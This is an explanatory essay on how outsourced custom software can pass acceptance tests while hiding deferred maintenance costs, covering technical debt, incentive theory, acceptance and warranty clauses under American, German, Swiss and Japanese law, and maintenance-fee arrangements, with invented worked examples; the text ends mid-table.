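# Acceptance tests, warranties and lifecycle contracts in outsourced software, and what they offer buyers of AI-delivered work

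## How delivered software can pass its tests and cost the buyer later

Custom software is software that an organisation pays a contractor to write for it, usually because no product on the market does what it needs. The buyer might be a ministry that wants a new payroll system, or a chain of shops that wants its tills linked to its stock records. The contract sets out what the software must do, what the buyer pays and when. Much of the money is commonly due at acceptance, the buyer's formal sign-off. Acceptance depends on whether the delivery meets the acceptance criteria, which are tests or conditions written into the contract.

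A delivery can meet every acceptance criterion and still turn out expensive. Faults may surface months later, small changes may take weeks, and a new supplier who takes over the code may not understand it. These are deferred costs, which the delivery causes but the buyer bears only later, perhaps a year or more after paying the contractor.

### From tender to replacement

In 2003 the Simula Research Laboratory, a Norwegian research institute, hired four consultancies to each build the same system independently, a small web-based tool for keeping track of Simula's own studies. *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, 2009) describes the purchase in detail. Three people wrote an 11-page specification of what the system had to do. Simula sent a call for tender to 81 consultancies and got 35 bids, all at a firm price, which means a sum that stays the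 same however many hours the work takes. It negotiated a little, checked the developers' qualifications and signed contracts with four of the bidders. Simula answered the programmers' questions while they built the systems. It then ran the acceptance tests and put the systems into use. The buyer's side spent between 85 and 155 hours on each system.

After acceptance there is usually a warranty period, in which the contractor fixes faults at no charge, and then a longer maintenance period, often under a separate paid agreement. During those years, according to SWEBOK, a standard reference guide to software engineering, defects appear in use, the surrounding software and equipment change, and users have new requirements. Eventually the buyer moves its data to a successor and retires the system.

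Most of the money seems to go on these later stages. Franco, dos Santos and colleagues (2016), in *An Analysis of Technical Debt Management Through Resources Allocation Policies*, put the share spent after a system enters operation at about 80 percent, citing the International Council on Systems Engineering rather than their own measurements. According to SWEBOK's *Software Maintenance* chapter, surveys over the years have attributed more than 80 percent of maintenance to work other than correcting faults. The University at Albany's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* divides maintenance into 50 percent enhancements, 25 percent adaptation to new circumstances, 21 percent correction of errors and 4 percent work to make future changes easier, but warns that these numbers are old and probably no longer hold. If they are even roughly right, a buyer should worry more about how easily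 the software can change than about how many faults it has.

### What an acceptance test can see

The ministry's payroll system could lack a required function, such as a way to pay part-time staff. It could have a fault, such as miscalculating the pay of anyone who joins on 29 February. Or it could pay everybody correctly but lack maintainability, which means that people cannot cheaply and safely understand, correct and change the software. For example, the programmers might have copied the tax rule into forty places, so that each change in the tax rate requires forty careful edits.

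In an acceptance test, a tester runs the software on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This works well for required functions, because the specification lists them and the tester can check each one. It catches only some faults, because nobody can try every combination of inputs, and a fault that appears only on an untried combination gets through. Lawyers and engineers call a fault a latent defect if reasonable inspection would not have revealed it. The test also doesn't measure maintainability, which is how easily the software can be changed later. Two programs can give identical outputs for every input even though one takes five times as long to modify. Finding this difference requires reading the code or trying to modify it.

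Simula's four systems clearly show the gap between test results and performance in use. The buyer tested the required functions thoroughly, and the researchers expected only minor differences in them. But when Anda and colleagues weighted the defects found in use by severity, the totals ranged from 10 for the best system to 31 for the worst. Only one defect appeared in more than one system. The counts are small, which the researchers list among the study's weaknesses.

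To assess maintainability, they measured the code's structure and hired two experienced outside programmers to read it, one for 60 hours and the other for 16. Maintainability was good in two systems and poor in two. One of the poor systems had little design, so small changes might be easy but larger extensions hard. The other had a structure far too elaborate for the job, and its builder was one of the two companies with the most time and money. So even a contractor who doesn't skimp on the work can deliver code that is expensive to maintain.

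Usability, by contrast, varied little across the four. Simula's specification covered usability more clearly than reliability or maintainability, and Anda and colleagues think this may have contributed to the result. They think most specifications do the same.

The experts' grades are still opinions about what future changes would cost, and testing them takes real maintenance work. For *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues hired six developers to carry out maintenance tasks on four functionally equivalent systems from different companies, and each developer spent three to four weeks on the work. Few buyers would delay acceptance for such a test. A cheap forecast from the code alone may not be a reliable substitute, because two of the 75 earlier reviews of software quality research examined in *Qualities of Quality* (Champion, Khatri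 and Hill, 2021) concluded that very little is known about predicting maintainability.

### Technical debt and who pays the interest

Technical debt is programmers' term for shortcuts in code or documentation that save effort now but make later changes more expensive. Cunningham (1992) introduced the comparison with borrowing in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on a program for managers of short-term investments. His firm built the program step by step from a working prototype and rewrote the older parts many times. He wrote that immature code "may work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer", but that too much of it makes a program impossible to master and hard to change. A little debt speeds up the work if the programmers repay it promptly by rewriting the code. Until they do, every minute they spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest.

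Later writers made the comparison more like bookkeeping. In the version that Franco and colleagues use, the principal is the cost of fixing the bad code, and the interest is how much more maintenance costs each year than it would on sound code, until the bad code is fixed.

Cunningham was writing about a firm that kept developing its own program, so the people who took on the debt also repaid it. In outsourced work, the contractor takes the shortcut and keeps the saving, while the buyer pays for the extra work it causes later. The buyer often doesn't know about the shortcut, because it doesn't show in how the code behaves on the day of acceptance.

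### An example with numbers

In an invented example, a buyer agrees to pay 500,000 for a system. The contractor saves 60,000 in labour by taking shortcuts, and the system still passes its acceptance tests. In the first year, the buyer spends 20,000 repairing faults that careful work would have avoided. In each of years 2 to 5, it spends another 5,000 on such repairs and 40,000 more on changes to the system than it would have with sound code.

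| Period | Extra fault repairs | Dearer changes | Buyer's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Each of years 2 to 5 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 |
| All five years | 40,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 |

The figures are undiscounted, so a cost in year 5 counts as much as one in year 1. They are also based on the assumption that a repair costs the contractor the same as it would cost the buyer. Under that assumption, a contract that makes the contractor responsible for repairs changes who pays for them but not how much they cost.

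The example keeps interest flat at 40,000 a year, but Franco and colleagues expect it to grow over time as later changes add shortcuts of their own. Five years may also be too short a horizon, since the same paper reproduces an estimate that outsourced applications still in use in 2005 were nine years old on average.

The contractor gains 60,000 and the buyer loses 200,000, so together they are 140,000 worse off than if the contractor had done the job properly. Both would be better off if the buyer paid a premium between 60,000 and 200,000 for sound code. But the buyer would have to be able to tell whether the code was sound, and the acceptance tests give the same result either way.

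A shortcut is sensible when the buyer knows about it and its later cost is less than the saving. Suppose the buyer needs the system for only one year, until something else replaces it. The shortcuts then cost the buyer 20,000 and save the contractor 60,000, so any discount between those two figures leaves both better off. If the buyer keeps the system for two years, its extra cost reaches 65,000, which is more than the contractor saved. Franco and colleagues similarly argue that taking on debt deliberately can be worthwhile, as long as its cost stays visible and under control. In the main example, the buyer does not know about the shortcuts, and their later cost is more than three times the saving.

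### Why effort goes where the tests are

The contractor in the example may have been honest but short of time, with a deadline and a list of tests to pass. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom analyzed this kind of situation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They wrote about teachers, factory hands and builders, but their argument applies easily to software.

Someone who pays for work with several parts may be able to measure only some of them. The worker's attention is limited, so giving more of it to one part makes it harder to attend to the others. If the payer ties money to the measured parts, the worker shifts attention towards them and the unmeasured parts get worse. Critics of bonuses for pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the exam and give up on curiosity and clear writing. A factory that pays by the piece may likewise get more pieces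 of lower quality, or worn-out machines.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's most striking result explains why home remodelling contracts rarely include a reward or penalty tied to the finishing date, even though builders often finish late and the delay can be miserable for the household. Contracts for commercial buildings often include one. Commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and monitor quality, whereas a householder cannot measure attention to detail or good advice. In their model, the job is worthless if the builder neglects those things altogether, and any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes the builder attend only to the date. The best contract therefore has no bonus. That conclusion depends on their assumption that people will do a fair amount of work without extra reward, which seems true of most builders and programmers.

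Their term for pay without such rewards is a "fixed wage", which is unrelated to a fixed-price contract. A software contractor paid a fixed price at acceptance is very strongly rewarded for measured results, because it gets its money when the tests pass and keeps whatever it saved during the work.

This problem is worse when workers don't own the asset they work with. Holmstrom and Milgrom also look at workers who produce something today with an asset that has to last, such as a machine or a shop. If the workers own the asset, strong rewards for output do limited harm, because they bear the loss when they neglect it. If somebody else owns it and nobody can measure its condition, the rewards for output should be weak. In the example, the contractor is strongly rewarded for output even though the buyer owns the software.

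How far the argument applies depends on whether the tasks compete. In the same model, if work on one task makes the other easier, paying for the measured task improves both. Programming includes both kinds of task. A clear structure helps a team get a complicated system through its tests, so the team has its own reasons to keep the code tidy, up to a point. Notes that explain the code to the buyer's next supplier do not help the team pass any test, so they are likely to be dropped first when time runs short.

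Contractors also care about their reputations. Halfway through Simula's purchase, the project manager at one of the four companies said he was tempted to cancel to avoid losing more money. The company finished the job to its usual standard to protect its reputation. It delivered well behind schedule, but its system was one of the two most maintainable. Anda and colleagues doubted that a buyer could count on this in a large project, where the buyer would probably have had to renegotiate the contract and pay more.

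## Acceptance tests and what the buyer settles by signing off

A buyer can't count on a contractor's concern for its reputation, so software contracts usually set out how the buyer will check the software and what happens if it fails the check. Signing off normally ends the buyer's legal right to return the software, and a buyer who signs carelessly can lose other rights too.

### Who writes the tests, and how long the buyer has

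m-Wise, a software company, once agreed to supply iTouch with a system that needed text-message connections to the British phone networks. Their acceptance clause is in Law Insider's *Common use of Testing and Acceptance Clause in Contracts*, a page from an online collection of contracts. Under it, m-Wise writes the test scripts, which are step-by-step instructions for each test, and supplies the data to run them on. iTouch may use these and any other tests it thinks appropriate.

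Buyers benefit from the right to add tests, because a supplier that knows every test in advance can build for those tests and neglect everything else. Buyers can also choose all the tests themselves, as in a website design agreement from the same collection. There, the supplier may object only if a test requires something outside the specification. If the supplier doesn't respond within seven business days, the customer's tests apply.

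iTouch must make reasonable efforts to run the tests within 14 working days of installation. A state government's contract for custom software, which appears in Law Insider's *Common use of Acceptance Testing Clause in Contracts*, allows up to 30 business days, and the tests take place in the environment where the software will actually run. The state does the testing unless the parties have agreed that the contractor will, in which case the state may watch or take part. Once the contractor has installed every part, a further round of tests checks that the parts work together.

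Even 30 business days is a short time to test some software. A ministry testing a monthly payroll system could run it only once or twice in those six weeks. Unless that period included the end of the tax year, the ministry would have to accept or reject the system before seeing it do a real year-end calculation.

### Severity grades and retests

Large systems rarely pass testing with no faults, so many contracts grade faults by severity and limit how many of each grade the buyer must accept. Suppose the ministry's contract has three grades. A grade 1 fault stops the payroll or pays people the wrong amount, a grade 2 fault disables a function that clerks can work around, and a grade 3 fault is something like a misspelt label. The ministry might have to accept the system if testing leaves no grade 1 faults, at most five of grade 2 and at most thirty of grade 3.

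Limits like these give the parties a reason to argue about grading. Suppose the system can't calculate back pay, but clerks can do it by hand in a spreadsheet. The contractor will call the defect grade 2, while the ministry, which has 3,000 people waiting for back pay, will call it grade 1. The whole acceptance payment may depend on the grade, so the contract should name someone to decide it.

Contracts without grades often rely on a word such as "material". The state's contract allows the state to suspend testing if it finds a material departure from the requirements. The contractor then has up to ten business days to correct it, and testing resumes for the rest of the 30 days.

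If the software fails iTouch's tests, m-Wise must correct it free of charge and iTouch tests it again. After one failed retest, iTouch may accept all or part of the software anyway. If it fails two more times, iTouch can end the contract and claim a refund. Under a contract for telecoms capacity in the same collection, the parties instead choose an independent engineer after two rounds of correction and retesting. The engineer decides whether the results meet the specification, and whichever side is wrong pays the engineer and the other side's extra testing costs. This procedure isn't specific to telecoms, and the ministry could use it to settle the argument about back pay.

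Under the website agreement, if the supplier investigates a failed test and finds that the customer's mistake caused the failure, the customer pays for the investigation.

### Accepting with conditions, and accepting by accident

A buyer may need a system before it works properly, as the Post Office did with Horizon and Queensland Health did with its payroll system. The buyer can then accept it conditionally. Under its contract with m-Wise, for example, iTouch can accept in writing while listing deficiencies that m-Wise must still correct. In American commercial law, a buyer who accepts or pays "under protest" or "without prejudice" keeps all its rights, according to the official comment that the D.C. Council publishes alongside the statute. Some contracts provide for one acceptance before the software goes live and another afterwards.

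A buyer can also accept software without deciding to. Under one software licence and implementation agreement in Law Insider's collection, the customer signs a certificate before going live, but it also accepts the software if it doesn't sign or doesn't supply test data. Putting the software into live operation counts as acceptance too, and it makes the payment due and starts the warranty period. A payroll office that has to pay people on the 28th could easily accept a new system this way, by switching it on while its testers are still halfway through their list.

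Buyers with more bargaining power exclude this outcome. Under the website agreement, using part of the site does not count as final acceptance. Boeing's *Computer Software Acceptance*, a standard clause for the aircraft maker's suppliers, lets Boeing run, test and even modify the software without accepting it.

When a contract doesn't cover the buyer's silence, a default legal rule applies, and that rule varies by jurisdiction. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that American states have enacted with small variations, and its Article 2 covers sales of goods. Under section 2-606, in the Illinois General Assembly's *What constitutes acceptance of goods*, a buyer can accept goods by telling the seller that they conform or that it will keep them anyway, by failing to reject them after a reasonable opportunity to inspect, or by acting in a way inconsistent with the seller's ownership.

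The US government gives itself better terms. Under its standard inspection clause for fixed-price purchases, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), the contractor remains responsible for anything wrong with a delivery if the government neither accepts nor rejects it. The clause was still in the regulation in March 2026.

Under section 640 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English text, the contractor must finish the work and set the customer a reasonable deadline for accepting it before silence can count as acceptance. A customer who then lets the deadline pass without refusing, or who refuses without naming at least one defect, has accepted. Section 640 governs works contracts, in which a contractor promises a result rather than just labour. *Werkvertragliche Abnahme*, a German seminar paper on acceptance, classes the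 great majority of IT contracts as works contracts. *Law on Works Contracts in Germany*, a guide from the Hamburg Chamber of Commerce (IHK), separates works contracts from sales contracts by whether the product is physical. Sales law covers movable goods made to order, while works law covers intangible things such as building plans, which custom software resembles more.

### Three German disputes about buildings

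German courts have had to decide what counts as acceptance under these rules. The leading disputes come from construction, but a software buyer would face the same questions.

In February 2010 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a client had never formally accepted a structural engineer's plans for a building. The court upheld the finding that the client had accepted them by its conduct, by the end of 2003 at the latest (decision reproduced by Omnilex, 2010). For this kind of acceptance, the client's behaviour must show the contractor that the client approves the work as broadly in line with the contract.

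Moving into a building can be such behaviour, but a client who has already refused acceptance can move in without accepting. In a case in the Bavarian state's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2021), a contractor who had sealed joints set the client a formal deadline of 22 June 2020 to accept the work. The contractor lost because the client refused within that time and named at least one defect.

If a client has expressly refused acceptance because of serious defects, moving into the building later does not count as acceptance, according to the law firm Silcher (2019), which cites a Munich appeal judgment of 2016 and a Federal Court of Justice order of 2018. Silcher adds that acceptance by use requires at least a chance to examine the work within a reasonable time. However, paying in full without reservation regularly counts as acceptance, even if the client had no chance to check the work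 first.

If courts treat switching on a payroll like moving into a house, the ministry should send its written refusal, listing the faults, before the first live pay run. It should also make sure its accounts department doesn't pay the full invoice in the meantime.

### When the buyer may refuse

Under the perfect-tender rule in section 2-601 of the American code, if the goods fail "in any respect" to conform to the contract, the buyer may reject all of them, accept all of them, or accept some commercial units and reject the rest (New York State Senate, *Buyer's Rights on Improper Delivery*). The rule is less strict in practice because the parties can agree otherwise. *Limitations on the Perfect-Tender Rule*, a law review note, also points to other sections that restrict it. American lawyers have long disagreed about whether software written to order counts as "goods" at all.

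The federal clause is similarly broad. The government may reject supplies or demand their correction if they are defective in material or workmanship or otherwise depart from the contract. It can charge the contractor for retesting after a rejection. The contractor must also disclose an earlier rejection when it submits the corrected item, so it can't resubmit the same item without the government knowing it was rejected before.

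A German customer, by contrast, may not refuse acceptance because of trivial defects. Blankenstein, writing for the legal publisher Haufe about building work, judges how serious a defect is by how much work the repair needs, how far the defect affects the whole, and whether it is only a matter of looks. He treats safety defects as always serious, even a missing stair rail that would cost a few hundred euros to install. Many small defects can also add up to a serious one, which is the reason for a limit of thirty grade 3 faults.

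In German works contracts, the customer pays after acceptance, but a customer who can demand a repair may hold back a reasonable part of the price, as a rule twice the cost of the repair. If the ministry accepts a 500,000 system with a fault that costs 10,000 to repair, it can normally hold back 20,000 until the contractor repairs the fault.

### What signing off settles

Acceptance under the American code ends the buyer's right to reject but does not by itself end other remedies, such as damages, according to section 2-607 in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Effect of acceptance; notice of breach; burden of establishing breach after acceptance*. But the buyer loses every remedy for a breach unless it tells the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the breach or should have discovered it. The notice need only tell the seller that the buyer claims a breach, so that the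 two can start negotiating, according to the official comment in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*.

Maryland has a separate statute for computer information, with much the same rule. In the 2005 text of Justia's *Maryland Commercial Law Section 22-610*, a party that has accepted a copy keeps its other remedies but must give notice and prove the breach. Proving the breach may be the most expensive part of signing off, because the buyer may have to pay experts to show where a fault came from after two years of updates.

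A buyer can sometimes revoke its acceptance. Section 2-608, in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Revocation of acceptance in whole or in part*, requires a fault that substantially reduces the value of the goods to the buyer. The buyer must also have accepted the goods either because it reasonably expected a repair that never came, or because it did not notice the fault, which was hard to find or which the seller's assurances had led it to miss. A buyer that revokes can also claim damages, according to the comment published by the D.C. Council. It must revoke within a reasonable time and before the goods change substantially for any reason other than their own defects. A buyer that has spent a year adding features to a faulty program may therefore have changed it too much to give it back.

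| | Uniform Commercial Code | US federal supply clause | German works contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for refusal | Any departure from the contract | Any departure from the contract | Any defect that isn't trivial |
| Buyer stays silent | Accepts, after a reasonable chance to inspect | Contractor stays responsible | Accepts, once a reasonable deadline passes |
| Buyer accepts despite a known fault | Can't revoke for it unless it reasonably expected a repair | Acceptance is final unless the contract provides otherwise | Keeps damages, but loses repair, withdrawal and price reduction unless it reserves them |
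| Fault appears later | Damages, or revocation if the fault is serious and was hard to find | Correction or partial refund if the defect was latent | Repair, price reduction, withdrawal or damages, within a time limit |

### Why hidden faults stay open

Federal acceptance is conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, "gross mistakes amounting to fraud", and any other exceptions in the contract. In those cases, the government can demand correction at no extra cost or a fair part of its money back. If the contractor does neither, the government can have someone else make the repair and charge the contractor. Boeing's terms make the same exceptions and add one for the seller's warranties.

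The exceptions for latent defects and fraud make sense. A buyer can fairly lose its complaint about a fault it saw, or would have seen with ordinary care, because it could have refused the delivery, but it had no such chance with a latent defect. If signing off also ended claims for fraud, a contractor who knew of a serious fault would gain by hiding it until the buyer signed. Under German law, a contractor who fraudulently conceals a defect can't rely on a clause that limits the customer's rights, and the customer has longer to sue.

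Swiss law is harsher on a buyer who doesn't inspect the work. Article 370 of the Code of Obligations, in the translation on droit-bilingue.ch, releases the contractor from all liability once the customer approves the work, except for defects that normal inspection could not have revealed or that the contractor deliberately concealed. A customer who doesn't inspect the work has tacitly approved it. The customer must also report any hidden defect as soon as they discover it, or they have approved that defect too.

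### The supplier's case for finality

Suppliers have good reason to want acceptance to limit the buyer's right to reject the work later. For example, a contractor that would charge 500,000 for a final sale might estimate a one in twenty chance that the buyer will reject the system years later and get all its money back. To expect the same income, it would have to charge about 526,000. Every buyer would pay the extra 26,000, including those who would never reject anything. These figures are invented, and one in twenty should not be taken as typical, but the contractor must include some such allowance in its price or it will lose money.

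Faults also get harder to prove with time. After three years, the buyer's staff have changed settings, other suppliers have connected their own programs, and nobody may be able to tell whether a fault was there at delivery. A buyer whose budget has shrunk might also bring up old faults to get a discount.

The American code gives sellers some protection against buyers who reject a delivery without naming defects that the seller could have corrected. Such a buyer may mislead the seller into doing nothing, and one purpose of section 2-605 is to protect sellers in that position, according to the comment published by the D.C. Council. A software development agreement in Law Insider's collection includes a stronger version for work delivered in parts. When the customer tests the whole system, it can't withhold acceptance of an earlier part because of a fault that it could have found when it first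 tested that part. This gives the customer a strong reason to test early, while the programmers still remember what they wrote, but it is hard on a customer without skilled testers.

A buyer can still get a hearing when decisions are final. Kaner (1997), in *Contracts for Testing Services*, suggests a quick procedure for disputes between software companies and the laboratories that test their products. The contract lists several experts whom both sides trust, and if managers can't agree, one of them hears the case in four to eight hours and rules within a week. Kaner thinks even a wrong ruling is often better than a long fight, because the project has usually fallen apart by the time a dispute reaches court. He is probably right about disputes over whether a fault is grade 1 or grade 2.

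### When bad structure is not a defect

Suppose the ministry accepts the payroll software, and six months later its programmers find the tax rule copied into forty places. The ministry wants the contractor to tidy up the code for free.

The buyer will probably struggle, because it has to show a departure from the contract, and the specification listed what the payroll must do but set no requirement for how easily people must be able to change it. Some contracts explicitly rule out such complaints. Under the software licence and implementation agreement with the go-live certificate, the software has not failed a test merely because it lacks "any facility or function not specified in the Specifications".

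The ministry might do somewhat better under German law, which sets a default standard when the parties agreed nothing about quality. The work must suit the use envisaged in the contract or, if the contract envisages no particular use, it must suit customary use and be of the quality usual for such work. The ministry could argue that tax rates change every year, so a payroll that needs forty careful edits each time doesn't suit its purpose. The contractor would reply that the edits are possible and that it never promised how long they would take. The ministry could make a similar argument from the word "workmanship" in the American federal clause. Under either law, it would need expert witnesses, who could offer only opinions, like the programmers who reviewed Simula's systems.

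The exception for latent defects doesn't help the ministry much either. The ministry must first prove that the copied rule is a defect, then show that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed it. If the contractor delivered the source code, it can argue that anyone who read the code would have noticed the rule.

Boeing's clause goes further than most. Boeing may review the design, the supplier's test cases and the code throughout development. If the software needs excessive computer time or storage, Boeing can reject it, revoke an earlier acceptance, or keep it and charge the supplier for the extra running costs. When Boeing rejects software that departs from the contract, it can also recover what it spends on corrections and changes due to the deficiencies, which comes close to making the supplier pay the deferred cost. But these remedies probably wouldn't cover a program that meets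 the specification and runs fast but is very hard to change, unless Boeing's reviewers had spotted the problem early and the contract gave them a standard to hold the supplier to.

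## Warranty periods and maintenance agreements

The warranty period starts once the ministry has signed off its payroll system. In a typical software warranty, the contractor promises that the software will meet the agreed requirements, so free repairs cover only failures to meet them.

### What the contractor promises, and for how long

Warranty periods are frequently twelve months long but may be as short as three, according to *IT warranties*, a section of the Virginia Information Technologies Agency's manual for state agencies that buy technology. A city's software licence in Law Insider's collection has a warranty of 270 days from acceptance. Iron Bow, an American IT contractor, can require its subcontractors on federal work to replace or correct what they delivered until six months after acceptance, unless the contract sets another time.

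A few months' difference in warranty length matters a lot for software with a yearly cycle. If the ministry accepts its payroll system in May, a three-month warranty ends in August, before the system has done a year-end calculation.

A warranty's wording matters as well as its length. VITA's sample clause requires the software to conform to "all agreed-upon requirements". The city's supplier promises that the software will perform according to the supplier's own published specifications, but also that it will be free from defects in design, material and workmanship. A ministry that found its tax rule copied into forty places would have a better argument under a promise covering design defects than under a promise of conformity alone, though it would still need experts to say what good design is.

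American sales law adds some implied warranties to a sale even if the contract doesn't state them. One, called merchantability, is that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Another is that they suit the buyer's particular purpose, if the seller knew of it and the buyer relied on the seller's judgment. According to VITA, suppliers generally prefer to disclaim both and offer a repair-or-replace warranty that gives the buyer little recourse. VITA advises agencies either to reinstate the implied warranties or to demand specific written ones in return for giving them up.

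VITA's long list of written promises includes ones the supplier might make that the software contains no viruses, that it infringes nobody's patents or copyrights, and that the supplier won't lock the buyer out remotely during a dispute. VITA suggests that the infringement promise should last indefinitely, even if the promise that the software meets requirements ends after a year. It also wants the warranty to cover fixes and enhancements. Under a one-year warranty, a repair in month eleven can easily break something that nobody notices until month thirteen, so the contract should give each repair its own warranty period.

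One item on the list, a promise that the product contains no known defects, comes close to covering shortcuts. A contractor whose programmers copied the tax rule forty times knows about it. But if "defect" means a departure from the requirements, the copied rule isn't one, and the contractor can honestly make the promise. A buyer could also ask for a list of known shortcuts. That would make it awkward for an honest contractor to keep quiet about them, though it would be hard to prove what a dishonest contractor's programmers knew.

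### Exclusions

A model contract from Japan's economy ministry limits the warranty on the external design document, which describes the system's screens, forms and connections to other systems. *Key Points to Check in Contract Documents for Contracted System Development* (2023), a guide by the Japanese law firm Monolith Law, explains the clause. The contractor must correct an error in the document only if the customer asks within an agreed number of months. It need not correct a minor error if the correction would be excessively expensive. Nor must it correct an error that came from the customer's own materials or instructions, unless it knew they were unsuitable and didn't say so.

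A buyer should be careful about accepting the second exclusion for the program itself, because bad structure often shows up as minor errors that are expensive to repair properly. If one of the forty copies of the tax rule rounds a few people's pay down by a cent, the error is minor, but the proper repair means rewriting much of the program. The contractor could refuse the repair because of its cost, or correct the one copy and leave the other thirty-nine.

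A contract may also carry no warranty against defects. Japanese law separates contracts for a finished result from contracts for effort. Monolith Law explains that under a contract for effort, the supplier must work with care but is not liable for defects as such. The model contract treats the early work of identifying the customer's needs as effort, because nobody can yet describe the result. A buyer who pays for programming by the hour may be in a similar position unless the contract adds a warranty.

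### Repair, replacement and refund

When the buyer reports a fault, the contractor normally gets the first chance to correct it. VITA's sample clause gives it thirty days after it receives notice. If it fails, the agency can hire another firm, and the contractor must reimburse the reasonable cost. This can cost the contractor much more than doing the repair would have, because an outside firm has to learn the code first. A repair that would take the original programmers two days might take the outside firm two weeks, and the cost rises if the code is hard to follow.

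Another clause in Law Insider's collection also gives the supplier thirty days, after which the buyer can choose a replacement or a refund. Unlike a replacement for a faulty laptop, a new copy of custom software would have the same fault, so a real replacement would mean writing the program again.

VITA also describes contracts that reserve the heavier remedies for a "fatal error", which stops the system from performing a vital business function. If the agency finds one within, say, six months, the supplier must modify or replace the software, offer a workaround, or end the licence and refund the software's depreciated value. For other errors, the supplier might promise only its best efforts. If the ministry's 500,000 system loses value evenly over five years, the refund at six months is 450,000. The ministry would still need a payroll system, so it would have to pay for a new tender and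 perhaps keep the old system running for another year.

### Liability caps and retained payments

A liability cap limits the total that the contractor must pay for damage, for instance to the contract price. Suppose a fault makes the payroll overpay staff by 2 million and the ministry recovers only 1.2 million, losing 800,000. With a cap of 500,000, the contractor pays at most 500,000 and the ministry bears at least 300,000. Contractors have good reason to insist on caps, because a firm that expects to earn 50,000 on a job can't sensibly risk a claim for millions. Without a cap, it might not bid, or it might charge far more.

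In the example of the shortcuts, however, a cap of 500,000 makes no difference, because the buyer's total extra cost is 200,000. The buyer can't recover most of that money because slow and expensive changes don't break any promise in the contract. A much lower cap, such as one year's maintenance fee, would matter for repairs. The contract should also settle whether free repairs count towards the cap. If they do, the contractor could stop making repairs once it has spent the capped amount on them.

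The buyer may also retain part of the price until the warranty ends. With a retention of 10 percent, the ministry would pay 450,000 at acceptance and 50,000 a year later. If the contractor ignored reports of faults, the ministry could pay another firm out of the 50,000 without going to court, and it would still have the money if the contractor went bankrupt. German law already lets a customer hold back money for a defect it can identify, but an agreed retention also covers faults that nobody has found yet.

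If the contractor borrows at 8 percent, waiting a year for the retained 50,000 costs it 4,000, which it will probably add to its price. It also has to worry that the ministry will invent faults in month eleven to avoid paying. A bank guarantee avoids most of that borrowing cost, because the contractor gets its full price at once and a bank promises to pay the ministry if the contractor doesn't make repairs. Neither retention nor a guarantee widens the warranty. The ministry had no right to demand a tidier program, so it can't keep the 50,000 because the code is tangled.

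### How much of the deferred cost a warranty covers

In the example from the first section, the contractor saves 60,000 by taking shortcuts that cost the buyer 200,000 over five years. Only 40,000 of that is for fault repairs, and half of the repairs come in the first year.

Under a 12-month warranty, the contractor therefore pays 20,000 but still gains 40,000 from the shortcuts, and the buyer still loses 180,000. If the fault warranty runs for all five years, the contractor pays 40,000 and gains 20,000. If later faults kept costing 5,000 a year, the warranty would have to last nine years before the contractor broke even, and few contractors would sign one that long.

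If the contractor also had to bear the extra cost of changes, it would have paid 65,000 by the end of the second year, more than it saved. So two years of responsibility for faults and changes would discourage the shortcuts more than five years of responsibility for faults alone.

These calculations overstate the effect of warranties because they assume that the buyer notices every fault, reports it in time and can show that the contractor caused it. If the ministry's clerks work around half of the first-year faults without reporting them, the contractor pays 10,000 instead of 20,000 and keeps 50,000 of its saving.

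In the example, a five-year fault warranty is not quite enough to help a buyer choose a careful contractor, although a careful firm should be more willing to offer one. The careful bidder spends 60,000 more on the job, while the careless bidder expects to spend 40,000 more on repairs under the warranty, so the careless bidder can offer the same warranty and still charge 20,000 less. If the contractor were also responsible for changes for two years, the careful bidder would be cheaper by 5,000. These figures are invented, and if shortcuts mostly caused faults rather than slow changes, an ordinary warranty would distinguish the two bidders well enough.

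Records of real contracts would need careful interpretation. If they showed fewer faults in systems with long warranties, the warranties might have made the contractors careful, or contractors who were already careful might have been more willing to offer them.

### How the maintenance fee changes incentives

When the warranty ends, a maintenance agreement usually takes over. The simplest kind pays the contractor by the hour, so the contractor gains from faults in its own work.

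Suppose the contractor in the example also gets the maintenance work and charges its costs plus 20 percent. In years 2 to 5 the shortcuts cause extra work costing 180,000, on which the contractor earns a profit of 36,000. Adding the 40,000 it kept despite the warranty, the contractor is 76,000 better off than if it had written sound code. That is more than it would have gained with no warranty and no maintenance work.

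A buyer could refuse to pay profit on repairs of the contractor's own faults. But in the example this removes only 4,000 of the 36,000, because most of the extra hours go into changes. In the old figures from the University at Albany, correcting errors accounts for about a fifth of maintenance.

This can happen without bad intentions, because a contractor with a deadline has less reason to spend another week on the code's structure if it will be paid to deal with the consequences. The shortcuts also protect the contractor from competition. They make the code harder for a newcomer to understand, so a contractor that charges too much is less likely to lose the maintenance work to somebody else.

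Under the second kind of agreement, the buyer pays a fixed yearly fee for fault repairs and pays for changes by the hour. The contractor now loses money on each fault, so it has a reason to prevent faults, but also a reason to classify them as changes. Suppose the payroll system miscalculates the pay of someone who works in two departments, and the specification never mentioned such people. The ministry will report a fault, and the contractor will send a quotation for an enhancement.

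The date when the parties set the fee is just as important. If they set it before programming starts, the contractor bears the cost of its own faults. If they set it at the end of the warranty, the contractor already knows how many faults to expect and can include the cost of fixing them in the fee.

The third kind is a fixed fee that includes changes. If the contract defines those changes by their result, the contractor pays for its own tangled code. For example, the contractor might promise to put each year's new tax rates into the payroll before the year begins. If it instead promises 600 hours of changes a year, the buyer again pays for the tangled code, because a change that needs forty careful edits uses up more of those hours.

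The table compares these arrangements over five years. Each row with a maintenance agreement also includes a 12-month warranty. The contractor's profit on hourly work is 20 percent of its costs, and the parties set any fixed fee in advance at a level appropriate for sound code.

| Arrangement | Contractor's gain from the shortcuts | Buyer's extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month warranty, then others maintain the system at cost | 40,000 | 180,000 |
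| Five-year fault warranty, others make changes at cost | 20,000 | 160,000 |
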